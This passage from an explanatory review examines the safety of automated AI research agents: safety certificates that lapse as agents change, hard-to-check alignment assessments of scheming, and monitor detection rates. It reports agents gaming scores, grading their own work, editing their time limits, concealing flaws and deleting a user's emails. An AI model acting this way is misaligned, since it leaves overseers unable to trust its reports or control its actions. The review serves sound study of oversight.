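The later artifact has a higher expected loss, but its mean probability is also slightly higher. Because the loss is logarithmic, the very low probability of 1/64 raises the expected loss a lot but barely affects the mean probability. A higher expected loss L lowers the minimum possible mean probability, 2^(−L), but the actual mean can be well above that minimum.

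The argument still holds if it is stated in terms of expected loss instead of probabilities. Loss is probably the better measure for safety anyway, since it reflects how the observer in the example is badly surprised half the time. But the revised conclusion only repeats the novelty condition. Any system that meets the definition will eventually produce results that a forecast predicts poorly if it is never updated. This leaves open whether a particular automated researcher meets the definition, and how quickly its results become hard to foresee.

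Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction, because behaviour that earns a high reward becomes more likely. But people can know which score a system will learn to raise without knowing how it will do so. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues studied had a single fixed score, and they raised it with tricks the researchers had not predicted.

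### Surprising results and dangerous ones

The harm from a search can be predictable even when its results are not. A program that searches for new theorems about whole numbers could surprise mathematicians forever without producing anything dangerous. Observers may not know which theorem it will find next, but they can be confident that it will be a theorem. By contrast, a computer worm that copies itself to every machine it reaches does a lot of damage even though its behavior is easy to predict.

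In the definition, the observer's choice of loss determines which features of an artifact count. A student, for example, attends to a paper's method and ignores its font. A safety team could choose a loss that depends only on how harmful an artifact is. A search might be entirely predictable by that measure even if its content is endlessly novel. Restricting a search's subject or tools can therefore make its harms easier to forecast even when its discoveries remain surprising.

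Novelty is also a poor guide to growing capability. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without gaining any information that improves its performance. They propose a different test for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain reward. For each level of expected reward, they calculate the minimum information about the environment an agent needs to reach it. They call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep reaching rewards that require more information, with the average information required growing in proportion to time.

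With eight possible actions, for example, 3 bits are always enough to specify the best one. An agent may keep learning about such an environment forever, but once it knows the best action, further knowledge cannot improve its choice. Zhu and Van Roy show that several standard bandit problems fail their test, and they construct one that passes. Their theory so far covers only bandits, so it offers no ready measure for an automated researcher. It suggests that a laboratory worried about dangerous capabilities should track performance directly, because the number of new ideas could rise when capability did not.

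### When a safety certificate lapses

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safety judgement about an open-ended system can expire. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from the artifact at time T, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. In their account, certification fails if there are times t < T < T′ with

R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε

so that an earlier artifact counts as acceptably safe and a later one does not. This defines a failure without proving that one will happen. If every artifact is harmless, the failure never occurs, however novel the artifacts are. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of human values. The formula for harm likewise needs information about which artifacts are harmful.

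Both estimates in the formula also come from the same observer at the same moment. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm, and a team at step 10 estimates 0.5% for artifact 20 and 3% for artifact 40. This team can see the problem and issue a certificate that expires before artifact 40. A team is in much more danger if it estimates 0.5% for both artifacts when the true risk of artifact 40 is 3%. The formula misses this case because it contains only estimated risk.

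The better evidence that certificates stop being valid comes from experiments on self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools, workflow or underlying model as they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent before and after three rounds in which it distilled strategies from its past work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds and 54.4% after them, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Only the agent's memory had changed, so a test of the underlying language model would not have detected the difference.

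Harmless experience can also have this effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also examines agents that change only through an external memory, while the underlying model stays the same. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that experience from harmless web and household tasks made later attacks on such agents more likely to succeed. Incidents in long runs suggest the same, including one in which an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an earlier safety instruction.

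These agents were trying to do their tasks better, not searching for novelty, and their safety declined as a side effect. The problem that Sheth and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it affects any agent that learns from its own work, including one with a fixed objective. An organisation cannot avoid it just by choosing the agent's measure of success.

The experiments also give some support to continued monitoring. When Shao and colleagues let two small models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten, safety declined gradually, so regular tests would have revealed the trend well before the end. *DoppelVet* (2026) checks every update before the agent keeps it, using comparisons instead of judging each update on its own. Over ten generations of self-updating, this reduced the share of runs with degraded safety from 30.39% to 0.43%. The result depends on a usable test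 of harm, which is hard to supply for an entirely new kind of artifact.

Another way to keep a certificate valid is to limit what can change. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, freezes the underlying model and lets the agent modify only a small add-on and the software around it. Each modification must pass a statistical gate, which issues a new certificate against a fixed error budget. Freezing the model narrows the search, because the gate can only select among behaviours that the model can already produce. The results come from single runs. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey*, it is still unknown whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property without any human input.

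### Three levels of incentives

Prediction matters partly because it is difficult to steer a search reliably towards safe results. Ecoffet and colleagues explain this difficulty by distinguishing three levels of goals. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the experimenter builds into the algorithm. If the search produces agents that can themselves learn, those agents also have agent incentives, which are the aims they in effect pursue.

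| Level | Training an image classifier | Evolution, treated as a search for beneficial intelligence | An automated research programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Correct labels for new images | Intelligent beings that do good | Useful findings and no harm |
| Explicit incentives | Accuracy on known examples | Survival and reproduction | For example, a reward for results that reviewers find new |
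| Agent incentives | None | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives | Whatever the agents have come to pursue |

The ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent's own incentives can diverge from one another. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt forever. This would satisfy the explicit incentive but defeat the ideal objective. Human appetite shows how agent incentives can diverge from explicit ones. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

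In directed search, people reward roughly what they want, but in open-ended search they reward what they guess will drive invention. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. A funder can change the rules for grants, but the effects reach laboratories through thousands of decisions by other people, so it is hard to tell which rule led to a harmful discovery or which change would have prevented it.

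A gap between what people specify and what an agent pursues is not always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including justice, love and intellectual life, exists because humans do not devote themselves to maximising reproduction. Most work on AI safety tries to close this gap, but an experimenter who imitates evolution might want agents to outgrow their original incentives. That would be reassuring only if there were reason to expect the agents to develop values people share. Ecoffet and colleagues treat this as an open question, which depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths that a reasoning agent could discover.

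Rohin Shah reviewed the paper in Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*. He thought that open-ended search would need much the same safety work as reinforcement learning with neural networks, and he expected the problems to be harder but of the same kind. The three levels support his view, since a directed search can also fail at each of them. The experiments on self-evolving agents support it too, since the agents' safety declined while they pursued ordinary tasks.

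Shah was especially interested in how an agent's environment could help control the outcome. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, for example, novelty search mostly failed once they removed two outer walls. For an automated researcher, the equivalent of the walls would be the data, tools and networks it can reach, which an organisation can set directly without guessing how an incentive will work out.

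The comparison with evolution is also imperfect because evolution had to produce agents with aims of their own from nothing, while a research system built on language models starts with agents whose tendencies come from earlier training. An organisation can test those tendencies before the search begins. This is a useful starting point, but Shao and colleagues' results show that such a test can go out of date within a few rounds of work.

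### Foxes, toads and the tape of life

Ecoffet and colleagues look to biology for evidence on whether people can control an open-ended process. The hopeful evidence is that breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and tamed foxes in only 30 generations of selective breeding. These cases show that agents produced by an open-ended search can respond very well to later shaping.

But breeding for tameness is a directed search that starts from an animal evolution had already produced. The breeder knows which trait they want, can see it in each animal and decides which ones reproduce. The foxes are therefore good evidence that people can correct what a search produces, but only weak evidence that they can predict what an undirected search will produce. The same method would work on an automated researcher's output only where people can recognise a good result.

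Interventions in ecosystems have often gone badly. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees". People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should be humble about predicting effects in complex systems.

The toads already existed when people moved them into a new environment, so their case is more relevant to releasing a discovery than to predicting one. It suggests that a discovery can do unexpected harm even if its discoverers understood it well in the laboratory. Both cases show that bad surprises happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because both are famous failures and Ecoffet and colleagues do not say how many similar interventions succeeded.

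Unrelated species often evolve similar solutions, as birds and bats both did with wings. This convergent evolution suggests that some results of evolution are predictable whatever path it takes. But the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not appear again if the history of life were rerun. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence too mixed for a firm conclusion, and propose rerunning computer searches to measure how much their results diverge.

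Both views can be partly right, because the general form of a result may be predictable even when its details are not. For safety, the general form often matters most. An organisation needs to know whether a search is likely to produce a biological weapon or a way around its security, but it may not need to know the exact molecule or line of code.

Current automated researchers seem to fit this pattern. Without direction, the agents of Wen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues tended to concentrate on a few families of methods, and some gamed their scores. An organisation can therefore expect such agents to try mostly familiar approaches and sometimes to cheat, but it cannot list in advance the ways they will cheat. People set all the questions these agents worked on, and even such broad forecasts may become less reliable once agents choose their own.

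## Checking results that have no clear test

An organisation that cannot predict where a search will go can still check each result as it arrives, which works well for tasks with a clear test. But in alignment research, the most important result is a judgement about how a future AI system will behave, and no test can settle that in advance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could lead an organisation to a convincing but wrong judgement even without trying to deceive anyone.

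### How honest research could mislead

The argument concerns a plan for aligning a series of AI systems, each more capable than the one before. People and many copies of Agent N do the alignment research for its successor, Agent N+1. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

An agent is scheming if it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the organisation deploys Agent N+1, which helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

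Bowkis and colleagues are worried about research that seems to have succeeded when it has not. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent N could be scheming and sabotage the research, or the researchers could find no way to align Agent N+1, in which case they would at least know that they had failed.

Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. This task has no clear test for success and is hard to supervise, and agents that learn it from people's flawed judgement will make mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. If these mistakes make the safety assessment too optimistic, the organisation may deploy a dangerous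 system before anyone notices them.

A paper may be wrong, or the researchers may combine correct papers badly. This is less of a problem in AI capabilities research, because a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with examples of current models' mistakes, including convincing but false mathematical proofs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures suggest that models become less reliable when a task is too hard for them, but they do not show that the resulting errors escape review. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim about undetected errors is mainly a prediction about harder work and more capable agents.

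### Why reviewers may miss more than they do in human work

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to find. Each is a more serious problem when agents also choose the question and the measure of success.

Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognise 80. If training removes nine-tenths of the recognisable errors and none of the others, 8 recognisable errors and 20 unrecognisable ones remain. The papers have far fewer errors, but reviewers can catch only 29% of those that remain, down from 80% before training. An organisation that judged the papers by how few errors its reviewers found would become too confident in them.

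Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that the model did not mention but identified at once when asked. Direct questions can therefore reveal some flaws, but a reviewer may not think to ask whether an agent that chose its own metric picked one that looks convincing to people and happens to favour its method.

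Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer looking for weak statistics or missing controls might never read the file name. Reviewers know the usual pitfalls of familiar questions, but they have no such experience with a question an agent has just invented.

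Some future alignment solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from vast amounts of data. A much milder version of this problem already exists. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite both papers because the writing was inscrutable, and a reviewer still found that one paper's many qualifications hid what the agent had done. People had written the questions those papers answered, but Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to drift further from familiar concepts as agents develop their own lines of research.

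Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it. More papers contain more errors in total, and reviewers rushing to keep up are more likely to miss them. Letting agents generate their own questions adds to the problem because they never run out of work, while having people set the questions places some limit on the volume.

Copies of the same model share weights, training data and biases from training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Scientists in different laboratories vary more in their habits and education. If the agents also invent the metric, a flaw in it affects all the research that tries to improve the score. Reviewers might check every paper against the metric and still miss the flaw.

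### Choosing what to study next

Deciding which questions a research programme should pursue is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Somebody has to judge whether each direction is worth the resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Reviewers can look for mistakes in a paper, but if nobody asks an important question, there is no paper for them to review.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* examines how AI companies delegate research to agents. In it, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that once agents set research priorities, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. According to the public sources they reviewed, people at the leading companies still set the broad directions and make the most important decisions, so an organisation can still choose whether to give up this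 control.

People can choose the wrong question too. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' LessWrong summary of their paper recalled the automation of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers carefully checked that autopilots met their specifications, yet aircraft flew into the ground with the autopilot working as specified. It took outside researchers who studied human behaviour to show that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. The commenter argued that a research programme needs people who can question its basic assumptions. Agents built on the same model would probably be poor substitutes for such outsiders.

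### Ten papers and one shared assumption

To show how correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading for the same reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", with an 80% chance of "safe" if the agent is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. Suppose also that all ten verdicts are "safe".

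The initial odds of scheming are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the papers are independent, each "safe" verdict multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.8, or one half:

0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

The chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all the papers is false. In that case each verdict is "safe" with probability 0.8 whether or not the agent is scheming, so the papers reveal nothing. The probability of ten "safe" verdicts is then

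if the agent is scheming: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108

if it is not: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The verdicts now multiply the odds of scheming by only about 0.1, which brings them to 0.025. That is a chance of about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than the first answer. An organisation that deploys agents only when the chance of scheming is below 1% would deploy this one if it treated the papers as independent, but not if it allowed for the shared assumption.

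| "Safe" verdicts | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

When the papers share the assumption, ten more hardly change the chance of scheming, and no number of them can bring it below 2.4%. Testing the assumption helps much more. If a test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after the original ten papers would be 0.27%. Reviewers with limited time should therefore look first for assumptions that the papers share.

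The 10% is itself a judgement, and if the right figure were 30%, the answer would be 7%. The team also has to know that the assumption exists, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that some connections between papers will be unknown. Comparing papers in pairs will not reveal every connection. If two coins are tossed, for example, knowing whether they matched doesn't help you predict either coin, but if you also know how one landed, you can work out the other. Connections can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

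Reading only a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent selects them, the organisation has to trust the agent's judgement about which matter most. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such methods may help. However, a diagram can include only the connections somebody has thought of.

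The aviation commenter gave a financial example of the same mistake. Before 2008, analysts priced packages of loans with a formula for how likely borrowers were to default together. They estimated that likelihood from years when house prices had only risen. The models worked while prices kept rising and failed together when prices fell. The commenter doubts that better methods for combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody inside the process had a reason to question which evidence it used.

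### How much people can check

Grading the two projects by Kirgis and colleagues took days and required experts on each question. Suppose checking one run thoroughly, including its logs, takes 50 hours. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on the task could check six runs a week. Checking all 1,601 attempts in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would take about 80,000 hours, or more than five years for this team.

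Most of those attempts were short training experiments and would not need such a thorough check, but even at five hours each, checking them would keep the team busy for about six months. Chen and colleagues say they required a short paper on every method partly because their agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. An organisation can also check a random sample. This is a good way to find common errors, including shared ones, as long as the reviewers can recognise them, but it is likely to miss a rare error in the one paper on which a decision depends.

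AI companies already face this problem on a much larger scale when they monitor agents for harmful behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that AI monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of these. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million. These figures show how little of the agents' work people can read, though they don't measure how carefully Anthropic checks its research results, because the reviewers are looking for misbehaviour.

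Pistillo and colleagues say that reviewers who cannot keep up must either approve work they have not properly checked or hand the checking to more agents. No company has published a test of how often its human reviewers miss problems, whether or not the monitors flagged them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many go undetected, much as American airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably understate how many flaws they normally miss. People can also plant only flaws they have thought of, so the method is least useful for the unfamiliar mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

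Human review of human research is not very reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Review in an automated research programme could therefore have serious weaknesses and still be no worse than at an ordinary conference. But a conference that accepts a bad paper does much less harm than a company that deploys a dangerous system because of one.

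### Correction by later research

Science has made great progress despite bad judgement by individual scientists. Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He accepted that other kinds may be especially hard to evaluate.

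Bowkis and colleagues agree that later research often corrects earlier mistakes. For example, physicists gave up the luminiferous aether after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. Correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and it can be slow. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper that helped establish a theory about the cause of Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years.

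The same process should catch many mistakes by automated researchers. If an agent claims that a training method makes a model less sycophantic, another team can repeat the experiment. The process is much less reliable for the overall safety assessment, because a mistake there may not be discovered until a dangerous system has been deployed.

A mistake might still not be fatal, because a misaligned system might misbehave in minor ways first and give people time to respond. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Their argument is strongest for future systems that give no such warning.

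### Benchmarks in place of judgement

Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that, in their own experiment, an objective benchmark decided whether a fix worked, so flawed human judgement could not let errors through. This is a good reply for the ten known failures they studied, because people had to judge a small set of benchmarks, which then scored 1,601 methods.

The experiment still depended on human judgement at the start. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They also had to decide whether a good score meant a model would behave well in practice, and they acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for real behaviour. Some of the scoring also relied on AI judgement. The agents, the monitors that approved their code and the system that ran the Petri tests were all versions of Claude. There is no sign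 that a blind spot shared by these models affected the results, but this arrangement would be bad at revealing one.

Benchmarks help most with problems that people have already recognised. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to measure. They suggest training a model to predict which rare failures are likely to appear next. Other failures may emerge only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test much slower. If the automated researcher chooses the benchmarks, someone has to check its choices, and that is again a task with no clear test, which the benchmarks were supposed to remove.

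A LessWrong commenter who tests AI in physical machines thinks good engineering can narrow the problem further. Testers can list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many they have covered and keep searching for kinds they have missed. This replaces one vague question about safety with many smaller ones that they can answer. The commenter concedes that the method does not help combine correlated evidence or show that a test is relevant to alignment. It is weakest where measuring a system changes how it behaves.

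### Trusting AI work less

Another commenter thinks Bowkis and colleagues overestimate the danger of false confidence. People usually give less weight to work they delegate to someone they trust less than themselves. They will know that some AI research is bad but not which, so it will change their minds less. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, because millions of papers by agents might be worth only as much as thousands by people.

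Careful researchers would plausibly give each paper less weight, but this does not solve the problem of shared errors. In the ten-paper example, a sceptical reader might let each "safe" verdict reduce the odds of scheming by only 10%, instead of halving them. After ten papers the reader's estimate would be 8%, which is more cautious than the 2.5% that allows for the shared assumption. After 100 papers it would be below 0.001%, although the correct answer would still be about 2.4%. Enough papers can overcome any fixed discount of this kind, so the reader has to doubt the papers as a group to avoid overconfidence.

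### AI help for reviewers

Agents could help people find the errors that matter. The AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that an agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the research agents gave both similar weight. The research agents also relied too much on the most lenient AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports.

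The agents' own AI reviewer was right to reject both papers, but as Kirgis and colleagues note, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing its judgement would require a mixture of good and bad papers.

Better software might make human reviewers more efficient. One LessWrong commenter has been building an interface that shows each project's hypothesis, lets the reader rerun an experiment with one click, and lists the assumptions and datasets that several projects share. This list would address the problem in the ten-paper example, at least for assumptions somebody has recorded. The commenter has not yet found a version good enough to replace their usual way of working with agents.

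Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they check. Using models from different developers might help, but much of their training data could still be similar.

### Training agents for work people cannot grade

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to become reliable at fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that more human feedback will not be enough. They see two main ways to achieve this but consider both unsolved.

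One approach is generalisation, which means training an agent on a task people can grade and relying on its skill to carry over to a harder task they cannot grade. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it would learn to design better ones, since both tasks require understanding how models behave. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn only to predict bad tests. The developer cannot easily check whether the skill has carried over, because that would mean grading the harder task. A good theory of how models generalise would remove this obstacle, but nobody has one yet.

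The other is scalable oversight, a group of methods for helping people supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), debate assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. Debate could also save reviewers time, since the judge might need to examine only the one point that decides the disagreement.

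For a safety assessment, that point might be how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one, and experts may disagree about this too. Breaking a task into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often that is true in alignment research. Existing methods also assume that the parts are easy to put back together. In a safety assessment each part is a probability, and a judge who got all ten papers in the example right could still combine them into an answer wrong by a factor of a hundred.

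Researchers can test these methods on problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. In another proposed test, one group of agents hides errors in a collection of papers and a team of people and agents tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses, but only for errors the first group knew how to create.

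Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. This would greatly reduce the amount people have to read. But if all the original papers depended on the same false assumption, the new studies could get a perfect score by repeating it.

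## Cheating, unauthorised actions and sabotage

Automated researchers can also commit misconduct, which Bowkis and colleagues treat separately from honest errors that reviewers miss. Misconduct includes metric gaming, research sabotage and unauthorised actions. An unauthorised action goes beyond what people have permitted, such as publishing a result outside the company. The three kinds differ in the agent's aim and in what people are likely to see.

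| Misconduct | What the agent is trying to do | What people are likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Metric gaming | Raise its score | A good score that an independent test does not confirm |
| Unauthorised action | Usually, finish its task | A forbidden step in the logs, even if the result is sound |
| Research sabotage | Damage the research without anyone noticing | A weak or misleading result that resembles ordinary failure |

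People can only infer an agent's aim from its actions and written reasoning, so some cases are hard to classify. In an early example, Sakana AI reported in 2024 that when some experiments ran past their time limit, its first AI Scientist tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This was an unauthorised action and could have made a failed run count as a success, but nothing suggested that the edit was meant to harm the research. The system could change the limit because it was set in code the system was allowed to edit.

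More freedom could make misconduct more common, harder to notice, or both. The rate reviewers observe is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases they catch. Suppose agents cheat in 3% of narrow tasks and reviewers catch 90% of cases, while agents cheat in 6% of open-ended tasks and reviewers catch 30%. The observed rates would be 2.7% and 1.8%, so the open-ended tasks would look safer even though agents cheated twice as often in them.

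### Loopholes and discoveries

Searching for a high score has long led AI systems both to cheat and to make real discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, most of them previously undocumented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. In another, a system got around human oversight of a task that involved handling physical objects.

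The collection also includes Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke a rule that players learn as children, and some onlookers thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals have since adopted the idea. Similarly, researchers dismissed some computer-designed physics experiments as impossible, but later work confirmed them.

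An organisation that rejected every strange result would reject discoveries like Move 37 along with the cheating. The rules of Go and the final score showed that Move 37 was a good move and not a trick. An automated researcher that chooses its own measure of success may leave reviewers with no such test.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish systems that exploit a badly specified score from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. They found both problems in language models and in older systems that learn by trial and error. Their cases can't show how often either problem occurs, because researchers are more likely to remember and report the striking ones.

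### When the agent controls the evidence

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) provides the best measurement of how often research agents game their scores. It tested 17 language models on 38 research tasks, with one session of up to an hour for each task. Eighteen tasks asked for a specific working product, such as a fast piece of code. The other 20 covered more of the research process and could end in a claim that left little evidence in the code. The instructions asked the agents to reach a pass mark and neither suggested nor forbade cheating.

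The agents gamed the score in 30.5% of sessions on the broader tasks and 2.9% on the narrow ones. An evaluator with access to each agent's full record identified the gaming, with help from automatic checks for actions such as reading hidden answers or changing the grading program. Every model gamed at least three tasks, and the type of task explained much more of the variation in gaming than the choice of model.

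The tenfold difference suggests that latitude makes gaming more likely, not just harder to notice. If the evaluator missed more cases on the broader tasks, the true difference would be larger. But the experiment compared two groups of different tasks and did not vary the freedom allowed on a single problem. Cheating is also harder to define when a task has looser rules, and the evaluator may have flagged some choices that a human scientist would defend.

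The most dangerous arrangement may be one in which people set the target and the agent produces the evidence that it was met. In one of the tasks, agents had to certify a model's performance and had a pass mark to reach. Every model that attempted the task built its own evaluation and graded itself. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents wide freedom but no score, and found no significant gaming.

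Explicitly forbidding cheating probably reduces it, but does not eliminate it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely gamed their scores when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked under explicit rules, but a monitor still caught some of them cheating.

Li and colleagues also let an agent design a measure of success. The agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to create a benchmark of ten tasks for other research agents and revise it over ten rounds. The system favoured versions on which the other agents scored poorly, because a benchmark that everyone passes is not very useful. The agent could easily have satisfied this rule by setting impossible tasks, so AI judges also checked whether each version was valid, correct and feasible.

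In one run, the fifth version produced the lowest scores so far, but the judges rejected it because it failed the feasibility check. In another case, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page. The download may have failed or the agent may have invented the source, and the file alone does not show which. The judges ran on the same model as the agent, so they may have shared its blind spots.

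Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on a benchmark whose subject and design were chosen by the agent. It scored 65.9% and 84.4% on two benchmarks for which people gave the agent detailed instructions and selected the sources. The comparison is weak because only one run had no human direction and its subject was different, but it doesn't suggest that the agent used the freedom to choose a measure better than people did.

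### Finding one command among hundreds

Even if gaming were no more common in open-ended work, it could be much harder to find. Li and colleagues built a test called HackBench to measure how well language models can find gaming in long records of AI research. The records came from 13 tasks, including the weak-to-strong problem that Wen and colleagues studied. The agents used a simple terminal and ran on either GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2.

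HackBench contains 169 records that include gaming. In 41 of them, the agents gamed the score on their own. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert gaming into an existing record and change the later output to match. Two other models checked these records, and people settled the models' disagreements. The researchers chose the mix of records, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat.

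A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which just one is part of the gaming. Each monitor had to list the commands it considered to be cheating. Li and colleagues measured precision P, the share of listed commands that really were cheating, and recall R, the share of cheating commands that the monitor listed. They combined the two into a score for each record:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

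| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Each figure is an average over all the records. Even the best of the eight monitors missed, on average, more than a quarter of the cheating commands in each record. But the F₁ score makes the monitors look somewhat worse than they would be in practice. If a record contains one cheating command and a monitor lists it along with one innocent command, its F₁ is only 67%, yet a person reading the list would find the cheating at once. However, the results do not show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on honest work, because every record in the test contained cheating.

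Some kinds of gaming are hard to recognise without knowing the subject. In one task, agents had to predict the next frames of a video in which digits move across a mostly black background. The scoring formula can give an almost black prediction a better score than a sensible one that puts the digits slightly out of place. Li and colleagues saw an agent exploit this. A monitor has to understand the task to see that a model making almost black predictions has learned nothing useful, and it has less knowledge to draw on when nobody has studied the question before.

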